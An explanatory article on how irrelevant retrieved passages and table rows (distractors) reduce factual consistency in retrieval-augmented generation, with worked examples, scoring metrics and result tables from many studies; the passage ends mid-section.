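# Irrelevant context in retrieval-augmented generation: how distractors damage factual consistency and what reduces the damage

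## Retrieved entries, distractors and factual consistency

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives entries from an outside source before it produces text. The entries can be passages, such as paragraphs of Wikipedia, or rows of a table. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the method under that name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They did so because what a language model learns in training is spread across its parameters and is hard to inspect or correct, whereas people can read and edit a document collection directly.

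The weak point is the lookup. A search rarely returns only the entry that the answer needs, and with several entries in its input a model may take a fact from the wrong one or join facts from two. Qin, Liu and colleagues (2019) gave an example of such a join in *Entity-Consistent End-to-end Task-Oriented Dialogue System with KB Retriever*, a study of systems that include an in-car assistant for drivers. The assistant draws on a table of nearby places:

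| Row | Place | Type | Address | Distance | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sigona Farmers Market | grocery store | 638 Amherst St | 3 miles | car collision nearby |
| 2 | Cafe Venetia | coffee or tea place | 269 Alger Dr | 1 mile | car collision nearby |
| 3 | 5672 barringer street | certain address | 5672 barringer street | 5 miles | no traffic |
| 4 | Valero | gas station | 200 Alester Ave | 2 miles | road block nearby |
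| 5 | Stanford Childrens Health | hospital | 899 Ames Ct | 5 miles | moderate traffic |
| 6 | Palo Alto Garage R | parking garage | 481 Amaranta Ave | 1 mile | moderate traffic |
| 7 | Teavana | coffee or tea place | 145 Amherst St | 1 mile | road block nearby |
| 8 | Willows Market | grocery store | 409 Bollard St | 5 miles | no traffic |

The driver asks for the address of the gas station, and the correct reply is "Valero is located at 200 Alester Ave". A faulty system replies "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct". Both values are in the table, but the name comes from row 4 and the address from row 5, so the driver ends up at a children's hospital. Row 4 is the gold entry, the one with the facts the answer needs. Any other rows the system retrieves are distractors, which do not contain the answer.

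### From question to answer

The two main parts of a RAG system are a retriever, which scores the entries and passes on the best ones, and a generator, the language model that writes the answer from them.

Before retrieval can work, someone has to divide the source into entries. A table is already divided, but running text has to be cut into chunks. Lewis and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each. This step can lose answers before any search takes place. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026) used 500 test questions. Chunks of 80 tokens (words or pieces of words) left 23 of them without an answer, partly because the pipeline discarded short leftover pieces. Chunks of 140 tokens left 3 without an answer.

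The retriever then scores each entry against the question. In most current systems, a neural network turns the question and every entry into vectors (long lists of numbers), and the score is their dot product, which is large when the vectors point in similar directions. A search for "financial earnings" can therefore find a passage about "quarterly revenue", an example from *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (Oche, Folashade and colleagues, 2025). Often a slower and more accurate model re-sorts the top candidates. The best K entries, typically 3 to 5 after re-sorting, go into the generator's input with the question.

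Scores of this kind usually pass through a function called softmax, which turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become shares of about 84, 11 and 4 percent. If the second score rises to 3, the first entry's share drops to 49 percent, although its own score has not changed.

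Lewis and colleagues used softmax to turn retrieval scores into probabilities. The generator also uses softmax in attention, the mechanism that weighs the parts of the input for each token the model writes. For example, when Qin and colleagues' system writes Valero's address, it gives the address cell of row 4 a probability of 0.817 and splits the rest among the row's other four cells.

The original RAG system ran the generator on each retrieved passage separately and combined the results, weighted by the retrieval probabilities. One version used a single passage for the whole answer. Another could draw on a different passage for each token, and when writing a quiz clue for "Hemingway" it took *A Farewell to Arms* from one passage and *The Sun Also Rises* from another. Most current systems paste all K entries into one prompt, which also lets the model combine them. Combining entries is necessary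 for a quiz clue like this one, but it can also attach a detail from one entry to the subject of another, such as giving Valero a hospital's address.

### Why K exceeds the number of entries needed

The gas station question needs only one row, like most questions of this sort. Qin and colleagues found that all the values in a reply came from a single row in 95% of navigation replies, 90% of replies in a set of restaurant dialogues, and 80% of weather replies. If the retriever always ranked the gold entry first, K = 1 would be the right setting and distractors would never reach the generator.

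Retrievers are not very accurate. In Lewis and colleagues' fact-checking test, the top passage came from a correct article in 71% of cases, and the top ten included such a passage in 90%. A miss is also hard to recover from. On one question set, their system answered only 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved passage held the answer. Designers therefore set K high to reduce the chance of a miss, but this adds distractors. With one gold entry and K = 5, at least four of the five entries are distractors.

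In Muthyam's measurements, the retriever found the right source paragraph for 72.6% of questions at K = 2 and 83.4% at K = 5. But answer quality, scored from 0 to 1 by word overlap, peaked at 0.540 with K = 3 and fell to 0.426 with K = 5. Some of that drop may be specific to the small generator, which accepts at most 512 tokens. The average input at K = 5 was 470 tokens, so some longer inputs may have been truncated.

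In other tests, the peak came at different numbers of passages or did not appear. In *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), the best setting was 3 passages for questions about materials and 5 for questions about adjuvants. In *AuthTrace* (2026), which covers questions about the writings of single authors, answers improved as the number of chunks rose from 5 to 10 to 15, even though the increase filled the input with plausible but useless passages.

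Questions that rest on several entries need an even larger K. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested recent frontier models on news questions that each need two to four facts, with K from 4 to 200. They concluded from a pilot of only 50 questions that, at realistic values of K, missing evidence limited the systems more than poor reading did. A large K looks better for a strong model that needs scattered evidence, but not for a small model looking up one address.

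### Kinds of distractor

Researchers sort distractors partly by how they got into the input and partly by what they look like, so the labels overlap.

A random distractor is one chosen without regard to the question. In experiments on text, it is usually an arbitrary Wikipedia passage, as in *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026).

A same-format distractor has the same layout as the gold entry but is about something else. In a table, every row except the gold one is a distractor of this kind. The hospital row has an address in the same column as the Valero row, so a system that has learned only to look in the address column can pick either address.

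A hard distractor closely resembles the gold entry or the question. For example, if a driver wants a grocery store with no traffic on the way and the answer is Willows Market, a hard distractor is Sigona Farmers Market, which is also a grocery store but has a collision nearby. To build hard distractors from text, Gao and colleagues took passages that a keyword search ranked high for the question, then used a language model to remove the ones that stated the answer in other words, since those would have been gold entries.

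The distractors a working retriever returns are hard ones, irrelevant passages similar enough to the question that the generator often answers from them. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu et al., 2025) gives the example of the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" and a passage with the birth date of Lincoln's son Robert. It found that the highest-ranked irrelevant passages were also the most likely to mislead the generator, and that adding a re-ranking model made those in the top positions even more misleading.

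A conflicting entry gives a different value for the item in question. The in-car table has no clear example because each place appears only once. The closest is its two coffee places, since a request for "the coffee shop's address" matches rows 2 and 7, which give different streets, each a mile away. A clear example would be a ninth row listing Valero at a different street, left over from before it moved.

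Liu (2026) shows in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* that conflicting entries reduce accuracy far more than entries that share only the target's format, which have little effect. Five small models had to recall a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from an input that also held statements of the same form about other things. They answered 97 to 100% of the questions correctly when no other statement gave a code for the river, and 25 to 52% when at least one did.

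Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) report a less reassuring result for same-format entries in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They hid one gold record among 300 and varied the others. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no mistakes when the others were unrelated filler or records from the same domain about a different attribute. When the others used the same template but described other entities, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%, though only Claude's drop was statistically significant. Records whose entities shared a surname with the right one did less harm, though they might be expected to do the most, with Claude at 100% and GPT-4.1 at 98.3%.

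The two results are compatible because Liu tested format-only distractors in inputs of up to about 2,000 tokens, while Ghaffari and colleagues filled about 20,000 tokens with them. A handful of same-format entries may do almost no harm to models of this generation, but several hundred may do more.

### Three meanings of consistency

Factual consistency means that the generated text agrees with the entries it should rest on. "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct" is inconsistent because row 4 gives another address. A dialogue reply can also contradict things outside the table. *Don't be Contradicted with Anything! CI-ToD* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2021) introduces a test set with separate labels for replies that contradict the table, the user's latest request or the earlier conversation. In one example, the driver asks for a route to Valero that avoids heavy traffic, and the system offers a route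 to Willows Market "even though with heavy traffic". This reply contradicts the request, the earlier conversation, which had been about Valero, and the table, which lists no traffic for Willows Market.

Entity consistency is narrower. It requires all names, addresses and other values in a reply to come from the same supporting row. In the in-car study, Qin and colleagues checked it on replies with two or more values, treating the row that shares the most strings with the whole dialogue as the supporting row. In the gas station conversation, this is the Valero row, which matches four strings, while the Teavana row matches one. By this measure, consistency fell as tables grew from one row to five. However, the check skips one-value replies such as "It is at 899 Ames Ct", which is just as wrong, and it would accept "Valero has no road block nearby", which contradicts row 4 even though both values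 come from that row.

Other researchers use "consistency" to mean that a system gives the same answer when someone rephrases the question. "Where can I fill up?" and "Address to the gas station" should both lead to 200 Alester Ave. A system that answers both with 899 Ames Ct is still consistent in this sense, even though the address is wrong.

None of these properties guarantees truth. Lewis and colleagues listed 82 world leadership posts that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked their system questions like "Who is the President of Peru?" using a copy of Wikipedia from one of those dates. With the 2016 copy, it named the 2016 office-holder 70% of the time and the 2018 one 4% of the time. Someone using that copy in late 2018 would usually have received an outdated answer that agreed with the retrieved text. Similarly, if Valero moves and nobody updates row 4,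 "Valero is located at 200 Alester Ave" remains consistent with the row but becomes false.

### Scoring the answer and the retriever

Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference answer, apart from trivial differences in form. If the reference is "200 Alester Ave", the full sentence "Valero is located at 200 Alester Ave" scores zero. Many researchers therefore accept any answer that contains the reference, but Gao and colleagues found that this looser test still rejected 36 correct answers out of 200 on one question set. Typical causes are "three" for "3" or "William Jefferson Clinton" for "Bill Clinton". They switched to a language model as judge.

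Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). The Valero sentence has seven words, three of which are in the reference, so precision is 3/7, recall is 3/3, and F1 is 0.6.

Entity F1 applies the same formula to table values instead of words, pools the counts over all replies in the test set, and runs from 0 to 100. Suppose the reference reply contains "Valero" and "200 Alester Ave". The faulty reply "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct" contains two values, one of which is in the reference, so its precision and recall are both 1/2 and its Entity F1 is 50. "Teavana is located at 145 Amherst St" scores 0, although both its values come from one row. A higher score is therefore not by itself evidence of better entity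 consistency, because a reply that mixes values from different rows can outscore a consistent reply about the wrong place. A score of 100 is also unrealistic. Human replies to the in-car dialogues scored 60.7, under a slightly different way of counting entities, presumably because two good replies to the same driver can mention different facts.

Recall@K is the share of gold entries that the retriever places in its top K. Answering whether the gas station is nearer than the hospital requires rows 4 and 5, so if the retriever's top three are rows 4, 6 and 7, Recall@3 is 1/2. Some papers, including *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-domain Question Answering* (2021), use the same name for a more lenient measure, the share of questions with at least one answer-bearing passage in the top K. By that measure, this question would count as a success even though one of the two rows is missing.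 The difference matters in practice because Banerjee and colleagues found that retrievers return at least one needed passage far more reliably than they return all of them.

String matching can also label the wrong rows as gold. "5 miles" appears in three rows of the in-car table, and a row is not gold just because it contains the words of the answer. Muthyam therefore counted a hit only when a chunk came from the right source paragraph.

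## What extra rows do to dialogue and table answers

If one row holds everything a reply needs, the other rows can only distract. One row was enough for most of the replies that Qin and colleagues examined. The lowest share was 80%, for weather, mainly because the wording of some replies matches no row. For example, one reply is "It's not rainy today", while the table has "sunny". If such replies are counted as supported by one row, the weather share rises to 99%.

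### From one row to five

Entity consistency was lower with five-row navigation tables than with one-row tables, which Qin and colleagues took as a sign that irrelevant information harms consistency.

The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The result appears only as a graph, for one domain, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The generator was a small recurrent network, which reads text word by word and keeps a running summary, with at most 350 hidden units. The labels for the supporting row are also only guesses based on string matching.

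The measure also favours small tables. With one row, a system has no wrong row to copy from, so it can hardly be inconsistent. A system that picked rows at random would score worse with five rows than with two. Some decline was therefore almost certain as rows were added, and only its steepness could be very informative about the system.

It is also unclear whether the retriever or the generator failed. This system picks one row before it writes a reply, and the check counts the reply as inconsistent if its values come from a row other than the guessed one. A retriever that picks the hospital row instead of the gas station row would lower the score even if the generator never mixed values from different rows. On the full navigation test, the version trained on the guessed labels was consistent in 65.8% of replies with several values, against 38.1% for an older system that spread its attention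 over the whole table.

### From one dialogue's entries to a shared knowledge base

A deployed assistant has to search far more than five rows. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Relevance Is a Guiding Light*, show what this brings in, using a dialogue from MultiWOZ, a set of conversations about hotels, restaurants and attractions in Cambridge. The user asks for a hotel called A and B Guesthouse. The system replies that it is in the east and moderately priced, and the user asks for the address and phone number. Four of the six top entries are nearly alike:

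| Name | Address | Area | Phone | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B Guesthouse | 124 Tenison Road | east | 3315702 | moderate |
| Carolina Bed | 138 Perne Road | east | 3247015 | moderate |
| Warkworth House | Wark Terrace | east | 3363682 | moderate |
| Rajmahal | 7 Barnwell Road, Fen Ditton | east | 01223244955 | moderate |

One faulty reply gives the address and phone number of Warkworth House. Chen and colleagues call this in-domain distraction, because Warkworth House is a hotel, like the place the user wanted. Another faulty reply gives the address and phone number of Rajmahal, a restaurant, which they call cross-domain distraction. The model can confuse the restaurant with the right hotel because their entries have the same columns, area and price. Only the name identifies the right row, and the user mentioned it two turns earlier. In each faulty reply the address and phone number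 match, so the user can't spot the mistake before calling the wrong business.

Researchers measure the effect by running the same systems in two settings. In the small setting, each MultiWOZ dialogue comes with its own seven entries, all of which fit the user's goal. In the large setting, the system searches the pooled entries of all the dialogues. The table gives Entity F1 on MultiWOZ for systems that write their replies with Google's T5 language model, in its Base or Large size. The figures come from Chen and colleagues and from Wu and Yu (2025), whose paper, *CaTER*, shares its name with their system.

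| System | T5 size | Seven entries | Pooled entries | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-TOD | Large | 50.61 | 47.13 | −3.48 |
| MAKER | Base | 53.68 | 50.87 | −2.81 |
| MAKER | Large | 54.72 | 52.12 | −2.60 |
| CaTER | Base | 54.72 | 52.43 | −2.29 |
| CaTER | Large | 55.72 | 52.97 | −2.75 |
| DF-TOD | Base | 52.52 | 51.61 | −0.91 |
| DF-TOD | Large | 53.17 | 52.96 | −0.21 |
| MK-TOD | Large | 52.97 | 53.26 | +0.29 |

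MAKER, which selects columns as well as rows before generating a response, lost between two and three points. DF-TOD, which trains its retriever on feedback from the generator, lost less than one point. MK-TOD with T5-Large gained slightly, although Chen and colleagues write that existing systems degrade "without exception". They report the small-setting score for their own system with T5-Base as 56.13 in one place and 55.13 in another, so it lost either 1.70 or 0.70 points.

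Differences of a point or less mean little here, because reported scores for the same system can vary by more than that. For MK-TOD with T5-Base in the large setting, Chen and colleagues report 51.35 and Wu and Yu report 50.09, a gap larger than DF-TOD's loss. MAKER's losses are harder to dismiss because they are similar at both model sizes.

Results are more mixed on CamRest, the restaurant dialogues that Qin and colleagues also used. Each dialogue has about two entries of its own, so pooling changes the task a lot. Q-TOD fell from 74.22 to 63.88, MAKER lost one to two points, and CaTER gained slightly at both sizes.

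These drops also combine two failures. The retriever can miss the gold entry in the pooled base, and the entries it returns instead can mislead the generator, which still receives only the retriever's top few entries. MAKER's retriever placed about 86% of the needed entries in its top seven, so missed entries must account for part of its loss.

Wu and Yu came closer to isolating the effect of distractors by varying the number of entries the retriever passes on from the pooled base. With more entries, recall rose steadily for every method they tried, so more gold entries reached the generator, but Entity F1 stayed flat or fell. The most likely reason is that the extra distractors cancelled the gain, although a generator that had already reached its limit would also produce flat scores.

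### A system that coped with extra entries

Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Performance on Seen and Unseen Dialogue Scenarios*, found almost no harm. Their system handles requests such as restaurant bookings by writing a call to an outside service, which must use that service's field names. The retriever looks up descriptions of services and fields in a store they call a cache.

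In one version, each cached entry lists everything a service can do and every field it accepts. The top entry was the right one in 84.4% of test cases, and the top five included it in 96.7%. Retrieving five entries therefore removed most of the misses, but it also brought in fields from similar services that the request did not need. On the development set, 65.8% of calls were right in every detail with one entry and 66.3% with five. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the system can learn to ignore irrelevant entries.

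That is a fair reading, but the equal scores could also result from two effects that cancel out. Supplying five entries fixes some calls where the top entry was wrong, but it may spoil others where the top entry was right. Comparing only the cases where the top entry was right would show whether the extra entries do harm.

Their error analysis suggests that distractors were not the main problem. In one example, the user confirms a table for two at a restaurant in San Jose, and the retriever returns five correct entries, including the fields "location" and "number_of_seats". The model instead writes "city" and "party_size", which it had memorised from other services in training. About 20% of the development turns had this problem.

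The task is also easier than finding a guesthouse in one respect. Zhang and colleagues note that fields and services are fairly easy to tell apart once the dialogue mentions them, whereas two moderately priced hotels in the east of Cambridge differ in little more than name, address and phone number.

### Open conversation, with and without retrieval

The studies so far compare retrieval that returns more distractors with retrieval that returns fewer. A model without retrieval has to rely on its memory, which can be much worse. Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) measured the difference in open-ended chat in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, using BART-Large, an older text-generating model from Facebook.

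In one study, each system responded to 100 conversation contexts on topics absent from the training data, and judges marked whether any part of each response was factually wrong or a mixture of ideas. They found such errors in 68.2% of responses written without retrieval. In one sample, the model wrote that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With Wikipedia passages to draw on, it correctly gave 1977 and France.

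| System | Documents | Responses with false or mixed facts | Responses with correct knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 0 | 68.2% | 34.1% |
| RAG-Sequence | 5 | 9.6% | 94.9% |
| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% | 93.2% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% | 88.7% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% | 96.1% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% | 81.4% |

The original RAG has two versions: RAG-Sequence, which uses one document per response, and RAG-Token, which can switch documents between tokens. FiD-RAG encodes each document separately, then lets the model attend to all of them as it writes.

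Retrieval of any kind cut the errors by more than two thirds, but going from 5 to 25 documents reversed part of that reduction. Each system received about 180 judgements, so RAG-Token's rise from 17.0% to 21.5% could easily be chance. FiD-RAG's rise from 7.9% to 19.8% is too large to be chance, though with 25 documents it still made far fewer errors than the model without retrieval.

Input length cannot explain all of this. RAG-Sequence and RAG-Token both run the generator on one document at a time, so their inputs are equally long when each retrieves five documents. RAG-Token still made more errors (17.0% against 9.6%), which Shuster and colleagues link to its design of fusing information across documents. The gap is only slightly larger than chance would produce, but it fits the idea that a model that can switch sources mid-sentence will sometimes join facts that do not belong together.

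The usual automatic score, word overlap with the human reply, did not reflect the harm. For RAG-Token, it stayed level as the number of documents rose from 5 to 25 (22.5 against 22.6 on familiar topics), while overlap with the passage that the human had used fell from 26.0 to 24.7. The judges also found the responses with 25 documents slightly more engaging, so a developer who relied on the usual score or on engagement would have chosen the setting with more errors.

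### Slips in tables by newer models

The dialogue systems above rest on models that are small and old by the standards of 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly*, tested newer ones, all open models that anyone can download. They gave each model a table and a question about it, so the retriever played no part, and looked for what they call data referencing errors. These are of two types:

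- **Incorrect citation:** the model gives a value that does not match the table, for example because it has confused two rows or columns. One model answered a question about an award with "Nikkan Sports Grand Prix (Fall)", which comes from the column for organisations. The right answer was "Best Supporting Actress".
- **Omitted information:** the model leaves out part of the table that it needs. One model listed every row of a table except the one for 23 October.

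A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, searched the responses for these errors. It had the correct answer to each question to help it, and a manual check put its accuracy at 92.67%. The table gives results on WikiTableQuestions, a set of questions about Wikipedia tables:

| Model | Responses with a referencing error | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.71% | 78.38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.04% | 77.14% |
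| Qwen3-4B | 16.18% | 75.69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.52% | 57.76% |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | 46.04% | 49.47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 46.48% | 55.71% |

The error rate also depends on the task. Qwen3-8B made such errors in 10.55% of responses on TableBench, a mixed set of table questions, and in 33.57% on FinQA, which uses financial reports. Table layout mattered little, with rates between 14.04% and 17.54% across three formats.

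Of the Qwen3-8B responses that contained one of these errors, 46.89% still ended in the right answer. On a test of true-or-false claims about scientific tables, the share was 65.57%, since a misquoted number often leaves the verdict unchanged. A user who copies a figure from the explanation may therefore copy a wrong one even when the verdict is correct.

Telling Qwen3-8B not to omit, miscite or invent table content reduced its error rate only slightly, from 14.04% to 12.50%. Training a model on table questions raised the share it answered correctly from 43.32% to 76.10%, but its rate of referencing errors also rose slightly, from 17.56% to 19.29%.

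Having the model rewrite its errors worked better. Yang and colleagues split each response into segments and had a second model, the critic, check each one. If the critic found an error, the first model rewrote that segment, up to eight times. With Claude as the critic, the largest gain in accuracy was 11.96 points, for Distill-Qwen-7B on TableBench. This overstates what a user could expect, because Claude could see the correct answer.

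They therefore trained a small critic that works without the answer. It cut Distill-Qwen-7B's error rate on WikiTableQuestions from 46.04% to 30.59% and raised its accuracy from 49.47% to 54.01%. Qwen3-8B, which already made fewer errors, gained only about one point of accuracy. A fresh attempt often succeeds, so many of these errors seem to be slips by a model that can read the table correctly. In preliminary tests, raising the model's attention to the whole table just before it cited a value also reduced later errors.

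Yang and colleagues blame the density of tables and the similarity of their rows and columns. Their main results do not test that explanation, because they did not compare answers to the same question with more and fewer irrelevant rows.

### Irrelevant rows or sheer size

Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, did vary the size of the tables, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. Some of their questions are simple lookups, such as the description of a given airline, for which nearly every row is irrelevant. Accuracy on these lookups, in percent, was:

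| Model | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 | 68.5 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.4 | 76.4 | 49.8 | 21.1 | 12.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.2 | 66.3 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 8.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.2 | 58.1 | 28.1 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 34.0 | 42.9 | 20.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

As tables grew beyond 2,000 tokens, the four small models' performance fell sharply, while GPT-4o-mini's barely changed. Choosing the wrong row may not explain the whole drop, since Llama 3.1 sometimes produced no meaningful output on large tables. All five models also did worse at 1,000 tokens than at 2,000, the opposite of what distractors would cause, so the question sets probably differ in something besides table size.

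GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on sums fell from 54.5% at 1,000 tokens to 14.8% at 8,000. The drop is weak evidence about the effect of distractors, because a larger table may simply have more numbers to add.

Wolff and Hulsebos also copied random rows and inserted the copies elsewhere in the same table. At 2,000 tokens, Llama 3.1's accuracy on sums fell from 41% to 20%, while Qwen2.5's stayed at about 30%. Wolff and Hulsebos expected the models to ignore the copies, but the prompt did not mention duplicates, so a model that included them in the sum had arguably followed the table it received.

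Cao and Liu (2025), in *TableMaster*, report the same general pattern on WikiTableQuestions. Accuracy tended to fall as tables gained rows, columns, cells or tokens, and it fell further for weaker models. Their system first cuts the table down to the part the question needs. Without that step, GPT-4o-mini had to work with the full table, and the system's accuracy dropped modestly, from 78.13% to 76.40%.

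In all of these size tests, irrelevant rows and length increase together, so the damage can't be attributed to either one alone. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) separated a different pair of causes, retrieval failures and generator errors. For each of 209 questions, they made near-copies of the right table, called siblings, that lack the answer. In their example, the question is which supplier had deliveries more than two weeks overdue in the third quarter of 2023. The retriever scores a table for the wrong period at 0.89 and the right table at 0.88, because the wrong one contains the value "14 days".

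They then compared answer quality, measured as F1 from 0 to 1, with what the retriever's hit rate would allow:

$$\text{Eff@}K = \frac{F1_{\text{top } K} \,/\, F1_{\text{right table only}}}{\text{Recall@}K}$$

An Eff@K value near 1 means that the generator uses the right table as well as it would if given only that table. The largest retriever placed the right table in the top five for about two thirds of the questions. The generator scored 0.755 when given only the right table, so it would have scored about two thirds of that, or 0.50, if the other tables had done no harm. It scored 0.330, so Eff@5 was 0.657. Eff@1 was 1.014 and Eff@3 was 0.751. The other two retrievers also had their lowest values at K = 5.

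The extra tables therefore hurt the answers, apart from any misses by the retriever. Retrieving five tables still worked better than using only the top one, which scored 0.139, because the right table came first for just 18.2% of the questions.

Five tables are also longer than one, so either the added length or the similarity of the sibling tables could have caused the damage. The record test by Ghaffari and colleagues separates these causes better, because it changed the content of the records but kept their number the same. Length is therefore unlikely to explain Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes among records that shared the gold record's template.

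## What irrelevant passages do to question answering

Text passages differ from one another more than table rows do, so the contrast between hard and random distractors is sharper with text than with tables. Researchers agree that hard distractors make answers worse, but they have disagreed about random ones, which seemed to improve answers in one well-known experiment.

### One extra sentence

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early test without retrieval, added one irrelevant sentence to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that each last two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence was about her neighbour buying shampoo and moisturizer every 10 months. With one prompting method, the model wrote that Maria buys soap every 10 months and answered $960.

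They started from 100 problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and used templates to make 58,052 variants with different extra sentences. They tested 4,000 of these, about 40 per problem. The results for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, were:

| Prompting method | Original problems solved | Variants solved | Problems solved in every variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, reasoning step by step | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6.0% |
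| One example, split into sub-questions | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18.0% |
| One example, written as a program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5.0% |
| No example, "Let's think step by step" | 44.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% |

The last column is a strict measure, because one mistake in about 40 attempts disqualifies a problem. The drop from the first column to the second is probably somewhat inflated. Shi and colleagues chose problems that some method had already solved, and the step-by-step method solved only 60.3% of a larger, unselected set. Some of the original successes may have been lucky, and any change of wording could have turned them into failures.

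The kind of irrelevant sentence mattered, and selection cannot explain that difference. With the step-by-step method, the model solved 80.7% of variants when the sentence was off topic (someone's shoe size, for example) and 63.1% when it was on topic. It also did worse when the sentence mentioned a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem. The size of the number in the sentence made less difference.

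Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its score from 72.4% to 77.8%. Taking the most common of 20 answers raised it to 88.1%, and the right answer was among the 20 for 99.7% of the variants. Many of the errors were therefore on problems that the model could solve.

Later models still lose accuracy on tests of this kind. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built arithmetic problems from graphs of quantities, which let them control the distractors precisely. They found that distractors affected both the steps a model chose and its arithmetic.

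Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, used much harder problems and put a long stretch of Shakespeare's plays in front of them. The models write out long reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, was:

| Model | Maths, problem alone | Maths, after Shakespeare | Science, question alone | Science, after Shakespeare |
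|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 85.1% | 82.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 84.1% | 82.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 78.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 89.6% | 89.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 81.6% | 78.0% |

The models did not mix Shakespeare into their solutions. In the reasoning that Rodionov and colleagues read, the models briefly mentioned the plays and dismissed them. But the models reasoned much less. On the mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 11,876 tokens of reasoning instead of 24,180.

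Most of the missing reasoning came after the model had reached a first answer, when it would normally check its work. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from reasoning that Qwen3-32B had written and had the model write them again. The model stopped reasoning within those tokens in 21% of cases when no irrelevant text came first, and in 46% when 16,000 tokens of it did. Irrelevant text can therefore lower accuracy even when the answer contains no fact from it.

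### Different answers to the same question

Poor retrieval can also make answers less stable. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (Hagström, Saynova and colleagues, 2023) tested Atlas, a small model that answers from 20 retrieved passages, on 21,830 facts. Each fact had several phrasings, such as "Anne Redpath passed away in" and "Anne Redpath's life ended in". The study measured consistency as the share of pairs of phrasings that received the same answer.

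Atlas normally searches separately for each phrasing of a fact, so its answers could differ because the passages did. To remove that cause, Hagström and colleagues gave Atlas the same 20 passages for every phrasing. The passages were relevant in one version, came from a search about a different subject (such as another person's place of death) in the second, and were random in the third.

| Passages supplied | Same answer across phrasings | Accuracy | Right for every phrasing |
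|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas's own search for each phrasing | 74% | 80% | 42% |
| Relevant, same for every phrasing | 79% | 80% | 48% |
| About another subject, same for every phrasing | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| Random, same for every phrasing | 58% | 42% | 22% |
| None | 60% | 41% | 24% |

Giving Atlas the same irrelevant text each time did not make its answers agree. Consistency and accuracy both fell well below what it achieved with its own search. Atlas did about as well with no passages at all, so the irrelevant ones did little harm beyond taking the place of relevant ones. This comparison is slightly unfair to the no-passage setting in the last row, because Atlas did not learn to answer without passages. The experiment never mixed irrelevant passages with the gold one, so it shows only what happens when retrieval fails completely.

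Changing the retriever can also change the answer. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Retriever Inconsistencies in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, compared 15 ways of retrieving text for the same questions. With ChatGPT as the generator, 62.2% of answers were correct with the best method and 54.0% with the worst. Yet with the worst method, ChatGPT correctly answered 26% of the questions it missed with the best one.

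Some of the variation in answers comes from differences between sources, since a Wikipedia copy from 2018 lacks later events. But answers also differed when two retrievers supplied much of the same text and both sets of passages contained the answer. When the generator picked out the wrong part of one set, it avoided that error with the other set about three times in ten. Li and colleagues attribute this to weak robustness to long and irrelevant text, which is plausible, though they did not vary the irrelevant text on its own.

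### The case for random passages

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) gave a small language model 10,000 questions that people had typed into Google, each with its gold passage, the Wikipedia passage containing the answer. The study then added either hard distractors, which were the retriever's top results that lacked the answer, or random passages from a collection of 21 million.

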